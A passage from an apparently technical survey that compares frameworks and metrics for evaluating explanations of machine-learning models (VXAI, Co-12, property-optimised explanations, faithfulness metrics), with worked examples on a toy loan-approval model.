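DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the web version of the framework, defines each property in one sentence. The table gives paraphrased definitions and the number of groups that contribute fully to each property. Some groups count toward two properties.

| VXAI property | Meaning | Closest Co-12 properties | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | the explanation is concise | compactness, covariate complexity | 5 |
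| Plausibility | it agrees with human expectations | coherence, contrastivity | 12 |
| Coverage | every case gets an explanation | none | 2 |
| Fidelity | it reflects the model's true reasoning | correctness, completeness | 18 |
| Continuity | similar cases get similar explanations | continuity | 6 |
| Consistency | repeated runs give the same explanation | consistency, in part | 2 |
| Efficiency | the method is fast and widely usable | none | 1 |

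Coverage, which is easy to confuse with completeness, is the share of possible cases that an explanation addresses. Suppose an explanation of the loan model consists of two rules, "approve if the applicant has income" and "approve if the applicant has savings". At least one rule applies to twelve of the sixteen possible applicants, so coverage is 75%, and the four whom the bank refuses get no explanation. Completeness is how much of the model's reasoning an explanation captures in a case that it does address.

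Continuity is broader in VXAI than in Co-12. It includes resistance to deliberate manipulation, and it applies to small changes in the model as well as in the input.

VXAI omits four of the Co-12 properties. Dembinsky and colleagues include only properties that a computer can measure, at least in principle. They exclude composition and controllability because these concern presentation and have no suitable computed metric. They treat confidence information as an additional explanation, which a tester should judge by the same seven properties. They consider context mostly part of plausibility, and the rest of it too subjective. These restrictions make the list easier to apply, but they also hide gaps. Co-12 shows that only two papers measured controllability, and someone who reads only VXAI may not realise that anyone wanted it.

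Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest a rough order of importance. Fidelity comes first, because if an explanation did not have to be true, it could be anything. Consistency and continuity follow, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency, which they call a bonus. They add that the order may depend on the application.

### Merging correctness and completeness

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that correctness and completeness differ in principle, but merge them into one property. They want their properties to be independent of each other, and they think these two are too closely linked in practice to evaluate separately. An explanation that omits a decisive feature and one that adds an irrelevant feature both misrepresent the model.

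Their catalogue contains evidence against this. The second-largest group, with 75 papers, covers incremental deletion and similar tests. They say these tests measure correctness when the most important features are removed first, and completeness when the least important are removed first, because the output should then stay high for as long as possible.

On the loan model these two tests can disagree. Take two rankings of the features for the applicant who has all four:

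- Ranking A, from the Shapley values: income, savings, credit history, postcode.
- Ranking B: income, credit history, savings, postcode.

| Average score after each removal | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Least important first (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Ranking A is better on correctness and ranking B is better on completeness because income and savings can replace each other. The tester has to remove both early to lower the score quickly, but needs only one of them plus credit history to keep it high.

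The argument for merging is much stronger when features don't interact. Suppose the bank used the formula 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.2c. Ranking A would then win both tests, with 0.375 against 0.40 on the first and 0.625 against 0.60 on the second. Under this formula, the two averages add up to 1.0 for any ranking, so a gain on one test is always an equal gain on the other, and the second test adds no information.

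Whether the two properties can be measured separately therefore depends on the model, and a framework meant for all models should keep two scores. Dembinsky and colleagues rely on this distinction themselves when they warn about trivial explanations, such as a heatmap that highlights a whole image, which they describe as certainly complete but unlikely to be correct. In *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a spring 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly likewise suggest replacing a single notion of fidelity with two. A comprehensive explanation contains everything critical to the output, and a sufficient one contains the minimum needed to reproduce it.

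The best defence of the merger is that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. Nauta and colleagues classify both the deletion check and the preservation check as tests of output-completeness, while Dembinsky and colleagues treat deletion checks as evidence of correctness and preservation checks as evidence of completeness. Combining "completeness" scores from the two traditions would mix different things, and a merged property at least avoids that mistake.

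### Contrastivity as a human expectation

Dembinsky and colleagues place contrastivity under plausibility because people expect the reasons for "car" to differ from the reasons for "dog". Metrics that compare explanations of two possible outputs for the same input count only towards plausibility.

But identical explanations of different outputs can be false, regardless of what people expect. If the bank's refusal score is 1 minus its approval score, and income's Shapley value is 0.3 for approval, then it must be −0.3 for refusal. A method that reported 0.3 for both would be wrong about refusal.

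A difference between two explanations is weak evidence of fidelity, because two heatmaps of random noise also differ. This point supports VXAI, but Dembinsky and colleagues do not apply the same standard elsewhere. They place both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests under fidelity, including the one that Co-12 lists under contrastivity, and a method that produced new random noise each time would also pass both.

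This placement also makes plausibility scores harder to interpret. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a truthful heatmap would overlap poorly with the outline of the animal, but it might differ sharply from the heatmap for "husky". VXAI counts both results as plausibility, although only the first measures agreement with people. Co-12 keeps them separate, which seems better here.

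### Different models, equal outputs

Dembinsky and colleagues define consistency as getting the same explanation from repeated runs on the same model and input. They do not require different models to get the same explanation, even when the models make the same predictions. Several models can fit the same data equally well for different reasons (the Rashomon effect), and truthful explanations of such models should differ.

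This objection is convincing against comparing the explanations of separately trained models, but less so against implementation invariance, which applies only to models that give the same output for every possible input.

The best argument for that requirement is that without it a bank could hide a penalty in its scoring. Suppose d is 1 for applicants from one area and 0 for everyone else, and the bank subtracts 0.1 × d from the score. The gradient for postcode is −0.1, so a gradient explanation shows the penalty. Suppose the bank also subtracts 0.1 × d × (1 − d). This term is 0 whether d is 0 or 1, so no applicant's score changes. But for applicants with d = 1 the gradient for postcode is now 0, so the explanation no longer shows the penalty, even though it still lowers their scores. Shapley values would still show it because they depend only on the scores.

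Dembinsky and colleagues list tests for similar problems under properties other than consistency. One group, under continuity, measures whether small changes to a model's parameters can alter its explanations while its predictions stay nearly the same. Another test, listed with parameter randomization under fidelity, shifts all the inputs and adjusts the model to compensate, so that its internal computations and outputs stay the same. Any change in the explanation then counts as a fault. They list direct comparisons between separately trained models mainly under plausibility, and warn that high or low agreement doesn't always reflect the quality of an explanation.

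Co-12's requirement is right for explanations of a model's behaviour, and VXAI's is right for explanations of its internal workings. If an applicant's answers are all yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, max(a, b) and a + b − ab always give the same number. A programmer checking the code still needs an explanation that distinguishes the two formulas. An applicant who wants to know which facts about her affected the score does not need that, and an explanation that changed with the formula would mislead her.

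### Efficiency

Dembinsky and colleagues add efficiency for practical reasons. It covers how long a method takes and the range of models it can handle, both of which already appeared in the 1995 list for rule extraction. They found one group of metrics for execution time and none for the range of models.

Efficiency fits poorly with the other six properties. If two methods produce the same numbers, their explanations are equally good, even if one takes a second and the other an hour. That is a reason to leave efficiency out, as Nauta and colleagues did, especially if someone later averages the property scores, since speed could then offset errors.

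Execution time is worth reporting, even if it isn't a quality of the explanation, because it affects the other properties. Exact Shapley values for 30 features generally require the model's output for every combination of features, which is more than a billion outputs. Researchers therefore sample the combinations, which makes results vary between runs, as Schiller and colleagues found on the wine data. A reader who sees a poor consistency score would want to know whether more computing time could have improved it.

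### One metric under two properties

Dembinsky and colleagues criticise earlier lists for forcing each metric into a single property, and they allow a metric to serve several. Of their 41 groups of metrics, 32 serve one property and nine serve two. Nauta and colleagues had already assigned ten of the 29 tests in Co-12 to more than one property, so VXAI is closer than Co-12 to giving each metric a single property. This is partly because VXAI merges some Co-12 properties, which reduced the number assigned to incremental deletion from three to one.

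The metrics in VXAI's largest group compare explanations with a known answer and count towards both plausibility and fidelity. For example, the overlap between a heatmap and a marked region measures plausibility if a person drew the region, and fidelity if the images are synthetic and the model has learned to rely on that region alone. The calculation may be the same, but each use of it normally supports a claim about only one of these properties. Of the 119 papers in this group, 69 use human annotations and 50 use synthetic data.

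By contrast, Dembinsky and colleagues count a small counterfactual change towards both parsimony, because it is short, and plausibility, because it is easier to believe. The smallest change that gets our applicant refused is to take away both income and savings, which alters two features. That count of two appears under both properties, so a profile with good scores for each would report the same measurement twice.

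### Gaps and unreliable metrics

Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones. They also advise using several complementary metrics and trying more than one reasonable choice of settings. They did not run the metrics themselves, and they leave open which ones agree in practice.

Coverage of explanation types is uneven. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions. For explanations in ordinary language, published work directly supports only two groups, comparison with a known answer and continuity under small changes to the input. Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted, but they found no paper that had done so.

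Dembinsky and colleagues also warn about some of the most popular metrics. They note the familiar problems with human annotations, deletion tests and retraining, and add that a heatmap can match annotations well just by highlighting the centre of every image. Some methods for generating counterfactuals already minimise the size of the change, so a small change is weak evidence of quality. They excluded four metrics from their 41 groups because they considered them conceptually flawed or unrelated to any of the seven properties.

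### Whether the disagreement is about words

Co-12 and VXAI are two of many lists of properties. Stumpf and colleagues report that at the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented early results from a review of such lists. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. He pointed to synonyms, overlapping terms and unclear concepts, and argued that researchers should pay more attention to what they are measuring, such as whether a person understands the explanation, the output or the model.

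Two lists disagree only about words if translating one into the terms of the other leaves every verdict unchanged. Many of the 250 are probably duplicates in this sense. Dembinsky and colleagues compared the main earlier lists and found that their core properties overlap substantially. For example, "stability" and "robustness" both stand for continuity. But translation would not settle the dispute over different models, because a gradient explanation that changes when the bank rewrites its formula fails under one requirement and may pass under the other. It would not settle the dispute over the merger either, because rankings A and B change order depending on which half of fidelity the tester measures.

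Stumpf and colleagues define stability as the consistency of explanations "for similar inputs or outputs", but discuss only similar inputs. Including outputs matters because two applicants can get the same score for different reasons. On the loan model, an applicant with only income and an applicant with only savings both score 0.8. Their Shapley values correctly give 0.6 to income for the first applicant and 0.6 to savings for the second. A tester who expected similar explanations for similar outputs would mark these correct explanations as unstable.

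Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys, including VXAI, and found that papers use the same name for metrics with different definitions and different names for the same property. They object that VXAI classifies metrics without addressing how researchers report them, and they propose a standard card to accompany each new metric. Researchers would use the card to state which property they mean, whose definition they use, what the metric assumes, when it is known to fail, and how a method could score well without being any better. For example, their sample card for a deletion metric describes how a method could score well by picking features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason.

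Such a card would let a reader see that two fidelity scores are based on different definitions. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that it would not resolve disagreements about which properties an explanation should have.

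## Optimising explanations for chosen properties, and the trade-offs this shows

Co-12 and VXAI are lists for judging explanations that already exist. Some researchers instead choose the properties first and then compute an explanation that scores well on them. This requires a formula for each property, and with these formulas researchers can work out which properties conflict and by how much.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects such formulas, starting with five years of papers from two major machine-learning conferences. Almost all of them fall under four properties: fidelity (correctness), robustness (continuity), compactness and homogeneity, which is on neither of the earlier lists. The paper leaves out plausibility (coherence) because a faithful explanation of a flawed model can look implausible.

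They also expect different users to need different properties. A loan applicant needs a short list of things to change, and each change should make a difference. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions would accept a longer explanation with some false leads, because missing a real one would be worse.

### Homogeneity

Homogeneity means that a property, usually correctness, is equally good for different groups of inputs. The rule "approve if the applicant has income" agrees with the bank on every applicant without savings but on only half of those with savings, a difference that its overall fidelity of 75% does not show.

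Subhash and colleagues give two formulas for homogeneity. The worst-group gap is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group. The mean gap is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of customers in four regions and is choosing between two explanation methods:

| Method | Fidelity in the four regions | Worst-group gap | Mean gap |
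|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 90%, 60% | 22.5 points | 15 points |
| B | 100%, 100%, 70%, 70% | 15 points | 20 points |

A regulator who wants to know whether any region gets much worse explanations than usual should use the worst-group gap, which favours method B. A bank that wants to treat customers in different regions as alike as possible might use the mean gap, which favours method A. A method with 60% fidelity in every region would score zero on both gaps, but no region would get better explanations from it than from method A. Balagopalan and colleagues, whose formulas define both gaps, found that making fidelity more equal across groups can lower overall fidelity. They suggested maximising fidelity for the worst-served group instead.

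### Average and worst-case continuity

Continuity can also be measured as an average or a worst case. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) compares an input's explanation with those of inputs within a chosen distance that get the same output from the model. Max-sensitivity is the largest difference, and average sensitivity is the mean difference.

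The loan applicant with all four features scores 1.0. Three neighbours also score 1.0, one lacking only income, one only savings and one only postcode. An applicant without credit history scores 0.8, so she doesn't count.

The cruder attribution from the first section, which removes one feature at a time, gives our applicant (0, 0, 0.2, 0) for income, savings, credit history and postcode. It gives the neighbour without savings (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), because nothing makes up for her income when the method removes it. The attribution for income is 0 for the applicant and 0.6 for the neighbour, although both have the same score.

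Shapley values change less abruptly. If v(S) is the model's score when only the features in the set S keep their values, and d is the number of features, then the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S with i added) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the feature's contribution over the sets of each size, then over the sizes. For our applicant, income adds 0.6 to any set without savings and nothing to a set with savings. Its average contribution is 0.6 for the empty set, 0.4 for sets of one feature, 0.2 for sets of two and 0 for the set of three, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Without savings, income always adds 0.6, so the Shapley values change from (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), as in the earlier continuity example.

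This table gives the change in each explanation as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences:

| Attribution | Without income | Without savings | Without postcode | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Shapley values look more continuous here, but this depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences instead, two changes of 0.3 count the same as one change of 0.6, so the two methods tie. Bhatt and colleagues leave the choice of distance open.

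Max-sensitivity suits cases where someone might choose the input on purpose, for example by altering a medical image slightly so that the explanation points away from a tumour. But a few isolated points can determine its value, so it may not reflect a typical input. Average sensitivity describes the typical case better, and a tester can estimate it from a random sample.

The single-removal attribution jumps because it measures the exact effect of removing each feature, and the effect of removing income changes when the applicant has no savings. The jump isn't an error, and making it smaller would require measuring something other than that effect.

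### Combining existing explanations

Bhatt and colleagues tried to improve continuity and compactness by combining explanations from several methods. They proved that the average sensitivity of a weighted average of two methods is at most the weighted average of their sensitivities. They concluded that a combination is no more sensitive than any of the methods alone, but this doesn't follow from the proof. For the change from four features to no savings, the explanation from an equal mix of single removal and Shapley values goes from (0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), a distance of 0.47. That is below the two methods' average distance of 0.51, but above the 0.42 for Shapley values alone.

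They also proved that the error of an averaged explanation, measured as its distance from an ideal one, is at most the average error of the explanations that went into it. This is useful to someone who can't tell which method is best, but the best method may still have a lower error than the averaged explanation.

Averaging explanations can make them less compact. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by entropy, using the formula that Schiller and colleagues later applied to the wine data. In their example, the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each put everything on one feature, so their entropy is 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed two search procedures. One moves from each explanation towards the average, and from the average towards each explanation, changing a feature's number only if entropy falls.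 The other repeatedly looks for the point of lowest entropy on the line between each pair of explanations.

To reduce sensitivity, they explained an input by combining the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours. A simple average over our applicant and the one without savings would give both (0.45, 0.15, 0.2, 0). The jump disappears, but the second applicant's explanation now includes 0.15 for savings she doesn't have.

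### Optimising the numbers directly

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, skip the existing methods and compute the attribution numbers themselves. Their procedure is POE, short for "property optimized explanations". Each property has a loss, a formula that is larger the worse the explanations do on that property. POE finds the numbers that minimise the weighted total:

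total = λ₁ × loss₁ + λ₂ × loss₂ + …

The user sets the weights λ. In the table, wₙ is the list of attribution numbers for input xₙ, f is the model, ∇f(xₙ) is its gradient at that input, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares.

| Standard name | Name used by Tadesse and colleagues | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | faithfulness (gradient matching) | Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² |
| Correctness | faithfulness (function matching) | Σₙ (wₙ · xₙ − f(xₙ))² |
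| Continuity | robustness (average difference) | Σₙ Σₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² |
| Continuity | robustness (maximum difference) | Σₙ maxₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² |
| None | smoothness | Σₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ (wₙᵢ − wₙⱼ)² |
| Compactness | complexity | Σₙ Σᵢ abs(wₙᵢ) |

Sₙₘ is the similarity of two inputs, and Tᵢⱼ is the similarity of two features. Smoothness compares the numbers within a single explanation. In an image, for example, neighbouring pixels should get similar importance.

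For the complexity loss, Tadesse and colleagues add up the sizes of the numbers, because this sum is easier to minimise than a count of the non-zero numbers. If the target for correctness is (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0) and complexity gets 0.4 times the weight of faithfulness, the best explanation is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), because the optimum takes 0.2 off every number and stops at zero. This explanation is shorter, but it omits credit history and makes income look less important than it is. The loss also measures length only roughly. It is 0.8 for both (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0), although the first has three non-zero numbers and the second has two. Entropy distinguishes them, at 1.08 and 0.56.

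Tadesse and colleagues point out that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model's gradient is the same everywhere, which makes the model linear. Even then, the properties can conflict. For the model 0.6a + 0.2c, the explanation (0.6, 0.2) has no faithfulness or robustness loss, but smoothness would be best if the two numbers were equal, and complexity would be best if both were 0.

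When the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, standard optimisation methods can find the minimum total. For gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, this total is a quadratic function of the numbers in the explanations. For maximum robustness, POE sets an upper limit for each input on how far its explanation may be from any other, and minimises the sum of these limits.

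The problem is harder when inputs arrive one at a time, because each explanation has to resemble those of similar inputs, which have to resemble others. Tadesse and colleagues handle this case with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for estimating a function from noisy observations. They treat the model's gradients at a sample of inputs as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function, and the weights determine how much to smooth it. They prove that, for gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, the result approaches the true minimum as the sample grows.

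This is tractable partly because attribution numbers can change gradually. *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies the related problem of weighing accuracy against users' preferences and cognitive limits. It proves that this problem is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

### What the weights do to the loan explanations

We can apply the weighted total to our applicant and the one without savings, using their single-removal numbers in place of the gradient and setting their similarity to 1. Credit history stays at 0.2 for both, and savings and postcode stay at 0, so only income changes.

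| Weights: faithfulness, robustness | Income, all four features | Income, no savings | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| almost 0, almost 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | almost 0 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the optimised explanation has lower losses on both measures than the Shapley values, whose losses are 0.18 and 0.36. Yet the Shapley values are easier to defend, because they treat income and savings alike for the applicant who has both, as the formula does, and correctly assign 0.6 to income for the applicant who has no savings. The optimised explanation assigns 0.15 to income and 0 to savings for the first applicant, and 0.45 to income for the second.

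An explanation is therefore "optimal" only for the chosen formulas. Tadesse and colleagues found that SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, had higher losses on both properties for some functions. They suggest this may be because SHAP has no settings to adjust. The loan example suggests another reason, that their faithfulness loss measures agreement with a quantity that Shapley values don't estimate.

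### The experiments

Tadesse and colleagues tested POE mainly on simple mathematical functions of three features, including cubic, periodic and exponential ones. They used a grid with 100 values per feature, between −5 and 5. They compared it with four other methods:

- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many randomly shifted copies of an input, with a setting δ for the size of the shifts;
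- LIME, which also has a setting for how far from the input it samples;
- AGG, which finds the best weighted average of existing explanations, here three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME;
- MOFAE, which uses a genetic algorithm (repeated random variation and selection) to produce a collection of explanations with different trade-offs.

For most of the functions, only POE covered the whole range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. AGG was limited by its six components. MOFAE left gaps in the range and did not let the user choose a particular balance. When Tadesse and colleagues added complexity as a third property, MOFAE missed many low-complexity explanations for one of the functions.

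With SmoothGrad, a larger δ reduced faithfulness for the cubic function and left robustness unchanged. For the exponential function, changing δ could make both worse. These results differ from the trade-off researchers generally expect, in which a larger δ improves robustness (continuity) but reduces faithfulness (correctness).

This follows from how averaging changes the gradient. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and its average over the shifted copies is 3x² + 3δ². The added 3δ² moves every explanation away from the true gradient but leaves the differences between explanations unchanged. For eˣ, averaging multiplies every gradient by e^(δ²/2), which is more than 1, so the errors and the differences both grow. For sin x, the factor is e^(−δ²/2), which is less than 1, and the expected trade-off appears. The effect of δ therefore depends on the shape of the model, which the user of an explanation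 method usually doesn't know.

The comparison favours POE by design, because POE minimises the same losses that Tadesse and colleagues use to score the methods. Their experiments support the claim that the other methods do not reliably achieve a chosen trade-off, but do not test whether people do better with the resulting explanations.

The meaning of robustness in these experiments is also unusual. Tadesse and colleagues gave every pair of inputs a similarity of 1, however far apart the inputs were. With gradient matching and average robustness, the best explanation then has a simple form:

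explanation = average gradient + k × (gradient − average gradient)

As the weight moves from faithfulness to robustness, k falls from 1 to 0, and every input ends up with the same explanation. This form of robustness is stricter than Co-12's continuity, which requires only that similar inputs get similar explanations. In a bank, the stricter form would make the explanation for a student depend partly on how the model treats millionaires.

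The experiments with images avoid this problem by basing similarity on the distance between inputs. Tadesse and colleagues explained 1,000 images for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and drew the sample for the Gaussian process from up to 1,000 other images. As the sample grew, the total loss quickly approached the loss reached by optimising for the 1,000 images directly. In pictures of single examples, SmoothGrad improved robustness, by reducing variation between explanations of similar images, but it did not improve smoothness across the pixels. POE could control the two properties separately.

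Changing the trade-off setting can change an explanation's top feature even when the model stays the same. Tadesse and colleagues compared POE explanations of a cubic function made with settings of 0.1 and 0.9. Agreement on the top feature was 0.78, where 1 means complete agreement.

For inputs with few features, POE took less than 0.01 seconds per setting, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, about 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. POE slows down when it has to solve a quadratic program, and Tadesse and colleagues list scalability as a limitation.

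The user still has to choose the weights. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) consider user studies necessary for finding the best explanation for a task, though testing every combination is impractical (*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*). According to Tadesse and colleagues, that work found that faithful explanations helped people check whether a model complied with rules, while robust ones helped them reason about what would happen if an input changed. These findings suggest which property to favour for a task, but not how much weight to give it.

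### When stability is evidence of correctness

Tadesse and colleagues treat faithfulness and robustness as competing goals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. It imagines a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds an internal unit that causes the masculine word. In the training data, all doctors are male and all males are doctors, so the unit might stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male". If an interpretation fails as soon as the sentences change, it probably reflected a coincidence in the data.

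This is a good argument, but by robustness Lee and colleagues mean that one claim about the model remains true for new inputs, whereas the robustness loss requires the attribution numbers to stay similar. In the loan model, the claim "income matters only if the applicant has no savings" is true of every applicant with income, so it is perfectly robust in their sense, yet it implies that the single-removal number for income must jump. Lee and colleagues also accept that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. Both readings of the translation unit could be reproducible, and only a test on which their predictions differ can decide between them.

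Stable numbers can also be evidence of correctness when instability would come from the explanation method or from tiny irregularities in the model. For example, the function x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) rises by about 1 for each unit of x, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. For someone who wants to know the effect of changing x by 0.5, the averaged gradient of about 1 is steadier and more accurate than the gradient at a single point. Subhash and colleagues cite a proof by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, smoothing an explanation makes it more faithful.

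The argument fails when the model changes abruptly at a scale that matters to the user. Suppose the bank subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone with debts above £20,000. An extra £200 of debt makes no difference to an applicant who owes £10,000, but it lowers the score of one who owes £19,900 by 0.5. A smooth explanation that gives debt a small effect for both applicants is wrong for both. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-Off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) describes methods such as GradCAM as smoothing explanations by substituting a surrogate model, and proposes a measure of the resulting "explanation gap".

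Bhatt and colleagues compare only inputs with equal outputs. This rule excludes the most obvious changes in the model, but it would not help with our two loan applicants, who both score 1.0. If both lost their income, the model would refuse one and still approve the other.

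## One property, several definitions: faithfulness and loan refusals

Tadesse and colleagues used two formulas for correctness, and an explanation can score well on one and badly on the other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask how a developer or auditor should choose when such formulas conflict. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Their category is broader than correctness on the Co-12 list, because it includes metrics that Nauta and colleagues count as tests of output-completeness.

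### Three formulas that disagree

Their main examples are three metrics. Infidelity comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019). Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Let s(x) be the model's score for input x, φ the list of attribution numbers and R a rationale.

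infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In the first formula, I is a change to the input, and the tester chooses which changes to average over. The attribution predicts that a change I will lower the score by φ · I. On the loan model, removing a feature turns a 1 into a 0, so φ · I is the sum of the attribution's numbers for the removed features. Lower infidelity is better.

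Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are graded versions of the preservation check and the deletion check, so a faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. To apply either metric to an attribution, the tester first takes the k features with the highest values as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest setting k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or averaging the results over several lengths.

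Here are the results for the loan applicant with all four features. We set k = 2 and averaged infidelity over the four single removals. Attribution P comes from switching income on before savings, so income gets the whole 0.6.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values: (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
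| Single removal: (0, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 0 or 0.6 | 0.2 |

P selects income and credit history, the rationale that passed the preservation check earlier but failed the deletion check. The Shapley values select income and savings, which passed both checks. The single-removal attribution ranks credit history first, with income, savings and postcode tied for second. Its sufficiency is 0 if the tester picks income or savings as the second feature, and 0.6 if the tester picks postcode.

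P therefore scores better than the Shapley values on sufficiency and worse on the other two metrics. Single removal scores better than the Shapley values on infidelity and worse on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they put two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. All three pairs of metrics meet this definition on the loan model. In the example Shanklin and colleagues use for their proof, the attribution with a perfect infidelity score comes last on both of the other metrics.

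One reversal anywhere is enough to satisfy the definition, so meeting it doesn't show how often metrics conflict in practice. The results in *ERASER* give some idea. DeYoung and colleagues scored explanations of text models produced with gradients, LIME and attention weights, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. On five of the seven datasets, gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, although the differences in sufficiency were all under 0.02. LIME scored better than both on both metrics on six datasets. So two metrics can rank methods of similar quality differently and still put the same method first.

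Infidelity can also rank the same attributions differently from one test to another. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible attribution depends on the changes the tester chooses. It is the gradient for very small changes to one feature at a time, the single-removal attribution for single removals, and the Shapley values for a particular weighting of larger and smaller removals. They present this as a strength, since one formula unifies several explanation methods, but it also means that the tester's choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. If we remove three loan features at a time instead of one, the Shapley values still score 0.045, but the single-removal attribution goes from 0 to 0.18 because it predicts no fall when income and savings are removed together.

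### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric by three components to make such choices visible. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is the rule for judging how well the model's response to each comparison fits the explanation. The aggregation combines the results into one score.

Comprehensiveness for attribution P uses one comparison, in which the applicant's income and credit history are both removed. Her score falls by 0.2 to 0.8, so the assessment is 0.2 and there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity over single removals uses four comparisons. P predicts falls of 0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the actual falls are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. The assessment is the negative squared error, so that higher is better, which gives −0.36, 0, 0 and 0. The aggregation is the mean, −0.09.

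They reconstruct eight metrics in this way, and a reconstruction counts only if it ranks every pair of explanations the same way the original metric does. The table shows five of the eight.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | changes drawn from a chosen distribution | minus the squared error of the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n features removed | the fall in the score, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
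| Comprehensiveness | the rationale removed | the fall in the score | mean |
| Incremental deletion | the top features removed, one more each time | the fall in the score | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the new score minus the old | mean |

Comprehensiveness and incremental deletion differ only in their comparisons, but other metrics differ in the assessment. Some reward a change in the score in either direction, while comprehensiveness rewards only a fall. Suppose the bank subtracted 0.1 for our applicant's postcode. Removing the postcode would raise her score by 0.1, so the rationale "postcode" would get −0.1 for comprehensiveness and +0.1 from a metric that ignores direction. The −0.1 is fair if the rationale is supposed to list what supported her approval, and the +0.1 is fair if it is supposed to list what affected her score.

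The scheme covers only feature attributions and rationales, and only tests that change the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. It therefore excludes ROAR, which removes the supposedly important features from the data and retrains the model, and the parameter randomization of Adebayo and colleagues. It also excludes comparisons with a known rule in synthetic data, because every assessment has to use the model's score. The assessments use nothing else about the model, so no metric in the scheme can show whether an explanation describes max(a, b) or a + b − ab, which give the same score for every applicant.

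### One relation or several properties

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics of faithfulness might disagree. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share one idea that is too general to apply until someone fills in the details for a particular use. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but get different answers because of measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason, and conclude that faithfulness is a single relation between explanation and model, but its general definition is incomplete.

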